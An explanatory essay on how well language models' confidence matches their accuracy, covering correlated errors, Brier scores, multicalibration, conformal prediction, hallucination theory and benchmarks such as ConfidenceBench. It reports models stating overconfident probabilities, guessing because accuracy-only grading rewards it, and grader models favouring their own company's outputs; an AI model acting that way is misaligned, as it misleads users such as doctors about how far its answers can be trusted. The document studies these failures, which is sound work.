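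Vardi and Sedoc themselves warn that a "stubborn" model could get Strong Warrant on everything. The certificate tests only the variations someone thought to include, so a missing variation can make a grade too high but never too low. A low grade is therefore more informative as a warning than a high grade is as reassurance.

### When several models agree

Asking other models might expose a mistake that one model makes every time. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. When they all agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98.5%. If their errors are identical, they always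 agree and are right only 80% of the time.

Even a few shared errors remove most of the benefit of agreement. Suppose each of the three judges is right on 80% of questions overall, but one question in ten misleads all three, and their errors on the rest are independent. When all three agree, they are right about 86% of the time.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

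When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared training. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract independent judges too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the same correct answer will both be marked wrong. Such cases would make up a larger share of accurate models' few apparent errors, which could partly explain why those models agree more.

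The rate also leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Suppose each is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, both are wrong on 12, and they give the same wrong answer on 9. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 9 of 12, or 75%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 9 of 28, or 32%. The 32% figure is more useful to someone who wants one model to catch the other's mistakes.

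Large groups of models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. On one of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. Such cases were rare, but anyone relying on the models' agreement would have been misled.

Shared errors also matter when developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as correct. The strong model often especially favoured models from its own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grading model against questions whose answers are already known.

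## What calibrated probability means and how it is measured

A doctor who has seen repeated answers from one model, or answers from several models, agree on porphyria still doesn't know how confident to be. A model can also give her a probability that its diagnosis is right, such as 90%. That figure is useful only if about 90% of the diagnoses to which the model gives that probability are right. The usual way of judging this comes from weather forecasting.

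### Forecasts of rain

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one shows that she was wrong, so we can only judge her forecasts together. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers all the days on which a forecaster gave a probability close to 30%. She is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of those days, and if the same kind of match holds for every other probability she uses. Dawid cites Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who showed in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

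For a language model, the event is that an answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the definition as

Pr(*c* = 1 | *p*) = *p*

where *p* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They point out that the correct figure can change while a model works. Suppose a model gets cases like the doctor's right in 60% of its attempts. Before it begins, 60% is the correct figure. If it then answers "appendicitis" after overlooking the normal scan, the probability that this particular answer is right is lower. The doctor needs the figure for the answer she has read.

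Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, however badly her forecasts have matched the weather so far. He thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure, and the result made him less confident in coherence as a universal standard. Oakes (1985) added that for any such forecaster one can describe a world in which she is miscalibrated. For example, it might rain on 80% of the days when she says 30%. A forecaster's certainty about her own calibration is therefore no evidence of it, and the same is true of a model's, so someone has to compare the probabilities with the outcomes.

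### Scoring a hundred answers

Suppose a hospital's model answers 100 diagnostic questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, and 48 of these are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of these are right. A second model assigns 72% confidence to every answer and also gets 72 right. The models are equally accurate but differ on three common measures of confidence.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and success. Testers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. They then average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The hospital's model scores 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06, and the rival scores 0, the best possible score.

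The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome. For the hospital's model, each right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total over 100 answers is 19.8, so the Brier score is 0.198. The rival's score is slightly worse, at 0.2016.

*AUROC*, the AUC that Wu and Zhang reported for faces, measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher stated confidence, with ties counting as half. The hospital's model has 72 right and 28 wrong answers, which make 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, and 960 are ties, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. The rival's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

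The rival is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If the hospital had time to check 40 answers, it could check the 40 that its own model gave 60% confidence and find 16 of the 28 mistakes. With the rival, it would have to choose 40 at random and would find about 11.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0. When Finlay and colleagues trained models to state calibrated probabilities, they kept a separate reward for right answers to prevent this.

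A model can be calibrated without using evidence about the case in question. For example, a model that ignored a patient's symptoms and gave each disease its frequency among the hospital's patients would be calibrated. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) likewise warns that a system can game calibration by always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event.

ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins and on chance. Suppose a model states 80% for half its answers and gets 90% of them right, and states 90% for the other half and gets 80% right. With one bin for both halves, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0, but with two bins it is 0.1. Even a calibrated model that states 75% for ten answers can't get exactly 7.5 right, so its ECE on those answers will be above 0. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the hospital's gap between 90% stated and 48 of 60 right. If each answer had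 a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model would get 48 or fewer right only about 1.5% of the time.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a probability *q* that her patient has porphyria, but she can write down any probability *p*. By her own lights, the Brier score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

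Her choice of *p* affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If her real probability is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for writing 0.7, 0.25 for writing 0.9 and 0.30 for writing 1. Lower scores are better, so she does best by writing the probability she believes.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Some simpler rules are not proper. Suppose the hospital penalized her by the plain difference between probability and outcome. If she believed the probability was 0.7, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for writing 0.7 but only 0.30 for writing 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, is also proper, but its penalty is infinite if she is certain and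 wrong.

Finlay and colleagues report ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC because ECE alone can hide a lack of discrimination, as it does for the rival.

### Where the difference between the models lies

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. *Calibration* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of right answers at that probability. (Murphy called this "reliability", but he didn't mean a tendency to give true answers.) *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share of right answers at each stated probability and the overall share. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall share of right answers.

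For the hospital's model, the three parts are:

- calibration: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.006
- resolution: 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.72)² = 0.0096
- uncertainty: 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016.

The Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, which for the hospital's model is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. The rival has 0 for both calibration and resolution, so its score is 0.2016. The hospital's model has the lower, and therefore better, score because its two levels of confidence separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, and this lowers the score by more than its overconfidence raises it.

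The hospital can correct the overconfidence by reading every 90% as 80%. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that such a statistical correction can always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. Better resolution requires better information. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general and shows that better information improves the resolution part.

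| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| The same model with 90% read as 80% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.50 |

The middle row probably overstates the benefit of recalibration slightly. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a decomposition based on a limited sample makes this benefit look too large. The hospital chose 80% after seeing these 60 answers, so it should test the correction on new ones.

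A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better discrimination. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) found that some signals from a model's reasoning often improved the Brier score without improving AUROC. A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose the hospital starts treatment without a laboratory test whenever a model's stated confidence is at least 85%. It would treat 60 patients this way using the uncorrected model, 12 of them for the wrong illness, and none using the rival. *The ACUTE Protocol* therefore proposes a measure based on expected utility, the average value of the decisions people would make using the model's confidence.

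### From a calibrated record to one answer

Suppose that when the hospital's model assigns an answer a probability of 90%, it is right 90% of the time, and it now assigns 90% to porphyria. The doctor knows this success rate, so if she knows nothing that sets this answer apart from the others given 90%, she should be 90% confident in it.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, states precisely what "nothing that sets it apart" requires. The doctor must regard the cases as exchangeable, meaning that the probability she gives a sequence of right and wrong answers doesn't depend on their order. De Finetti proved that a person who regards a long series of cases this way, and learns only the long-run frequency, should adopt it as her probability for each case. The cases don't have to be alike. A teacher may know that some students are brilliant and others weak, but if she can't tell which are which,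 the overall failure rate is still her best estimate of the probability that any one of them will fail. If she learns that one student is particularly bright, she should no longer use that rate for him.

A doctor usually knows too much about her patient to treat the cases as exchangeable. Suppose that, of the 40 answers to which the hospital's model gave 60%, all 20 about common illnesses were right but only four of the 20 about rare illnesses were. The model is calibrated over the 40 answers but not over either half. Its 60% is far too low for a patient with a common illness and far too high for one with a rare illness, so the reference-class problem still applies when the model states a probability.

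Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the objection to risk scores that institutions use to judge people. In her example, 80% of the people with a score of 8 have the predicted outcome. The rate is the same for black people and white people, and for 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, but it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8, and 70% of white 20-year-old women with that score have the outcome. Her probability could be 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group one uses. Hu concludes that calibration within certain groups can establish what Emily's score means only if someone already has reason to think those are the right groups. Anyone who had a general way to find the right group could look up its rate directly and wouldn't need the calibrated score.

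Hu also argues that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, since one can always define a group as the cases a predictor got wrong. This argument is limited because nobody could pick out that group before learning the outcomes. Dawid's 1982 theorem excludes such selections for the same reason. Emily's sex, however, is known in advance, so her case is a real failure of calibration. The practical question is whether a model can be calibrated on every group people could identify beforehand.

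### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard called multicalibration that comes close to this. It requires a predictor to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group in a large collection chosen in advance. The groups can overlap, and the collection might include every group that staff can define by four recorded attributes, such as women under 40 with abdominal pain and a normal scan.

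Their algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the outcomes don't match the prediction, shifts those predictions towards the outcomes, and repeats until it finds no more mismatches. Each shift reduces the squared error, just as reading 90% as 80% did, so the process ends and the final predictions are no less accurate than the original ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that correcting each group only once fails as soon as groups overlap. A correction for women, for example, can miscalibrate the predictions for patients under 40.

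Multicalibration protects only fairly large groups that a program can identify from the recorded data. If the hospital doesn't record a medication that can trigger porphyria attacks, the program can't use it to define a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that calibration on every subgroup is infeasible, since it would require essentially perfect predictions from a small sample. They also show that multicalibration is as hard to compute as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing in noisy data. This can be very hard for rich collections of groups.

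Multicalibration can also need much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the acceptable calibration error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. This applies when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks; the ordinary rate still holds if the number of groups is fixed. Measuring a given predictor's multicalibration error can also be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated predictor, so a hospital can't assume that it will be able to check a supplier's claim.

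Hu accepts that multicalibration can improve predictions but thinks it helps only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference-class problem. She is right if the aim is to find the one true probability for Emily, but *On Individual Risk* suggests a more modest aim. If two sets of forecasts use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset that can be selected with it, they must agree more closely as cases accumulate. On this view, a person's probability is relative to what the forecaster knows about her, and it can change when the forecaster learns more. Dawid warns that such forecasts may not exist and that people usually can't compute them. Even so, a doctor can use "the probability given what the hospital has recorded" if she adjusts it for what the hospital didn't record.

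### Conformal prediction

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions another way to calibrate a language model from outside, which is to wrap it in a conformal procedure. Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of possible answers and a guarantee about how often such lists contain the right one. Suppose the hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, and its model gives every possible diagnosis a probability.

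1. For each past patient, staff calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
2. They put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives the new patient 60% for porphyria, 25% for lead poisoning and 10% for appendicitis, the list contains porphyria and lead poisoning.

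The procedure guarantees at least a 90% chance that the list contains the true diagnosis, as long as the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 past ones. In that case, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model's lists are longer and may be too long to help.

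Exchangeability can easily fail, for example if the hospital moves the procedure to a clinic with different patients, or if a company updates the model after staff have set the threshold. It also fails if the 99 patients were routine cases and the doctor consults the model only when she is puzzled.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose that out of 1,000 new patients, 900 have familiar symptoms, and their lists contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time. The other 100 have abdominal pain, weakness and a normal scan, like the doctor's patient, and their lists contain it only 45% of the time. The lists are then right for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, exactly 90%, but miss the diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients who resemble the doctor's. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it is based on comparing the new patient with all the past patients together.

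Staff could run the procedure separately for patients with those symptoms, which would give that group its own 90% guarantee, but they would need at least nine past cases in the group. With fewer, they could guarantee 90% only by listing every diagnosis. The 90% is also an average over the different sets of past patients a hospital might have. For any one set of 99, the true coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

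### Probabilities for settled questions

People disagree about what a 30% chance of rain means. *On Individual Risk* describes a survey in which some pedestrians in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, while some in Amsterdam thought it meant how much rain would fall. The standard meaning is that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day three times out of ten.

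That meaning is harder to apply when the answer is already fixed. In 2011 Barack Obama said there had been about a 55% chance that Osama bin Laden was in the house American troops raided, though bin Laden was either there or not. The doctor's patient, too, already has porphyria or doesn't. The meaning is even harder to apply in mathematics, because a theorem couldn't have been false. If a model gives an 80% probability to a statement that is in fact a theorem, the 80% can't be the share of occasions on which the statement is true.

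On a frequency interpretation, the 80% means that four in five of the statements to which the model gives 80% turn out to be true. It describes the model's answers, not the theorem. This reading doesn't require the model to believe anything, and testers can check it whenever they can find out which statements are true. It also explains why a record on unrelated facts is relevant. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* discusses someone who estimates quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. The estimates are related, even though the quantities aren't, because the same person makes them. Likewise, if only 60% of the unrelated statements to which a model gave 90% were true, that is a reason to doubt its next 90%.

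Others interpret probability as a degree of belief. A mathematician who hasn't found a proof can reasonably be 80% sure that a statement is true. But the laws of probability, strictly applied, rule this out because they give every logical truth a probability of 1. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. A common response is to require a person's probabilities to respect only the logical connections she has worked out.

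De Finetti defined a person's probability for a statement as the price she would regard as fair, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the statement is a theorem and she sells a ticket for 80 cents, she is bound to lose 20 cents, but only a buyer who already knew the statement was true could be sure of making that profit.

These interpretations can be used together. If a model has been right about 80% of the mathematical statements it rated 80% likely to be true, a mathematician has a reason to be 80% sure of the next one, and the price she would pay for a ticket shows how sure she is. But testers can count successes only on statements that someone has already proved or refuted. Those may be easier than open ones, so a model could be calibrated on them and badly overconfident about an unsolved conjecture.

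## How well calibrated language models are

People use "a model's confidence" for three different numbers, and a model can be calibrated on one but badly overconfident on another. Anyone who calls a model calibrated therefore has to say which number they compared with its success rate.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Token probability* is the probability a model assigns to the next token, such as the 0.6 for "intermittent" in the reply to the doctor. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends on the wording as well as the content. If a model would write "acute intermittent porphyria" with probability 0.4 and the abbreviation "AIP" with probability 0.3, each probability is lower than the diagnosis's total of 0.7. Many companies also don't let users see these probabilities.

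*Agreement between samples* is the share of repeated answers that mean the same thing. It was 70% when seven of the doctor's ten answers were porphyria. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of count.

*Stated confidence* is the number a model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates a figure such as "90%" token by token, like the rest of its reply, so the figure may not match the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens or how often its answers agree when it is sampled repeatedly.

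Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that if the reasoning text has concluded that the answer is C, the model will give a high probability to writing "C" next. That probability mostly reflects what the model has just written, so it is little help in judging whether the reasoning was sound.

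Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, explain why the ordinary Brier score is unsuitable when a confidence figure is meant to estimate the model's success rate on a question, not the chance that one particular answer is right. Suppose a model gets the doctor's case right in 70% of its attempts and states 70% every time. Its average Brier score will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, even though its estimate of the success rate is exactly right. Yang and colleagues show that the 0.21 comes entirely from the variation in the model's answers, and they subtract it to judge the success-rate estimate. A hospital would need the success rate to decide how many times to run the model on each case.

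### Before and after post-training

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the token probabilities large models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities on such questions were well calibrated after pre-training but much less so after post-training, the later stage in which people or programs score a model's replies.

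Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pre-training tends to produce calibration. Pre-training penalizes a model by its logarithmic score on the training text, which is a proper score. Suppose a model gives "appendicitis" a probability of 30% in sentences where the training text continues that way only 20% of the time. Lowering that probability toward 20% would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. This makes the model's probabilities match what people write, so they match the truth only where people write what is true.

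Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2025 that base models, which have had only pre-training, can also be calibrated over meanings. If a model's sampled answers are grouped by meaning, the share in the largest group roughly matches how often that group's answer is right. They also found that post-training with reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored replies more probable, tended to break this calibration.

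Training that rewards right answers could cause this. Suppose a base model gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. Choosing the most probable answer every time earns the most reward, because it is right more often than any other. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 1, but it is still right on only 70 questions. Michael and colleagues suggest another cause, that the people who score replies may prefer confident ones.

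Neither cause prevents a post-trained model from stating accurate probabilities when asked. This matters to the doctor because nearly all the models people use are post-trained, and stated confidence is usually the only figure she can see.

### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model must write some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to test whether a statement is true, by checking whether the model gives it a high enough probability. So a model can't reliably write true statements where no test can distinguish them from false ones. They prove that the model's error rate must be at least about twice the test's error rate on an even mixture of true and false statements. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the test would be wrong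 almost half the time, so almost all the dates the model writes would be wrong.

The next step is to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a method due to Alan Turing, the chance that the next birthday from the same source would be a new one is about 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%. A model can only guess at those. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

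*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of examples, and δ measures the model's miscalibration. In this case the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a false date at least 18% of the time. With only 1,000 examples, the third term would be larger than 1, making the bound useless.

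Calibration here means that the model's writing matches its training text, and in particular that it gives a date about as often as the text does. A model that replied "I don't know" whenever someone asked about an obscure person would avoid giving wrong dates, but it would no longer match the text. Because a model can decline to answer in this way, OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

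The bound is a minimum, and it applies only to facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues think this may be because a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database. They give a similar explanation for mistakes in counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

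The theory suggests which parts of an answer the doctor needs to check most carefully. A model is much more likely to make up a patient's reaction to an unusual drug, which may appear in a single case report, than the main symptoms of porphyria, which appear in thousands of texts.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing even with a 5% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini because it attempted almost all of them, but it got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined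 to answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, a model with a 70% chance of being right would average 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points by answering, while one with an 80% chance would average 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

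Kalai and colleagues tested whether the way answers are scored affects which methods look worth adopting, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. To reduce errors, they had a model answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two replies disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. Right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

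They then told the models the scoring rule along with each question. The method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. For a penalty of zero, they changed the method to choose the better of the two replies. Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A doctor who asks a model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure should therefore expect it to answer too often.

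### Objections to the theory and its remedy

The evidence that grading causes hallucinations is indirect. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring would lead a developer to reject a method that reduces errors. Nobody trained models under the old and new scoring to compare how often they hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use.

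Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, object that a model that declines to answer when unsure loses too many right answers. To avoid this, it must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration doesn't ensure. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC, a measure of this ability, of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

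A small experiment in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) shows a similar tradeoff in a real model. GPT-4.1-mini got 63.9% of 532 yes/no questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, a cautious prompt raised its accuracy on the questions it answered to 74.4%, but it answered fewer than half, so it got only 31.8% of all 532 right.

Yona and colleagues recommend that a model answer anyway and express its uncertainty honestly. By their standard, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. This keeps more right answers and requires only that a model's words match its own behaviour. But it tells the doctor no more than repeating the question would, since a model could be confident by this standard and wrong every time. Yona and colleagues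 accept this and call such cases honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can correct.

When a model declines to answer, the harm also depends on whether someone else can. If a hospital sends the declined cases to a specialist, it uses some of the specialist's time but still gets the right answers. If the user has nobody else to ask, the objection is much stronger.

### ConfidenceBench

Most people can see only the confidence a model states. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. They cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered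 every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

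These scores combine accuracy with the quality of the stated probabilities, so they don't measure calibration alone. One way to separate the two is to compare each score with what the model would have scored by giving its average accuracy as the probability that each answer was correct. That baseline is the accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. The fourth column of the table gives it, calculated from the published accuracies.

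| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score for always stating average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence between answers. The volunteer gained the most from this and had the lowest ECE, but one person is too few to show how people in general would do.

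The comparison with random guessing also makes the models look worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than a guesser who always states 25%, but it was right 67% of the time, and it is harder to predict which answers are right at that rate than at the guesser's 25%. Its stated probabilities still scored better than a constant 67% would have. Of the five models below the baseline, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating its average accuracy every time, so a doctor would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence.

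Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent in the test. Within a family, larger models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 at its highest, so reasoning beyond the standard setting did not improve its score.

Some results reflect the design of the test. Several models refused to quote from copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25%, the figure the instructions gave for guessing, but were right more often than that, possibly because the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended. Two hundred multiple-choice questions also can't show how a model would do on an open question such as the doctor's, where it has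 to produce the diagnosis itself. Companies have released newer models since the test.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

An average can hide cases where stated confidence is least accurate. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems from law school admission tests, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

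People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence varies less than accuracy. A model that stated 75% confidence in every answer would be overconfident on a test where it got 60% right and underconfident on one where it got 90% right.

Difficulty is hard to measure on ordinary questions, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test in which they could calculate it. They gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at death and give the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used American life tables to calculate the true probability for each guess. The models' average stated probability of being within one year was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the stated average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

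Reasoning models did much better on this test. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. A high correlation doesn't prove good calibration, because a model whose stated confidence was always half the true probability would have a correlation of 1. But the reasoning models' average confidence was also close to their average probability of being right, at 53.5% compared with 54.2%. The other models were overconfident on average, at 66.5% compared with 52.8%.

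Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, since the other group included older and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. LifeEval's difficulty is also obvious, because a guess within one year is harder than one within 20, while nothing in the doctor's question shows how hard it is. Michael and colleagues also excluded any question that one of the models failed to answer in the required form. These failures included 54 replies such as "maybe", and only 86 of the 230 logic problems remained in the analysis.

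If the pattern holds for medical questions, lowering every stated probability by nine points to correct for average overconfidence would make the figures too low for routine cases. The figures would still be too high for puzzling cases, where a doctor most needs the correction.

### Training models to state better probabilities

Developers can train a model to state more accurate probabilities. In reinforcement learning that scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, stated confidence makes no difference to the score. Damani and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty:

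reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence receives 0.99, a wrong one at 90% receives −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% receives −0.01. Because the Brier score is proper, a model receives the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right.

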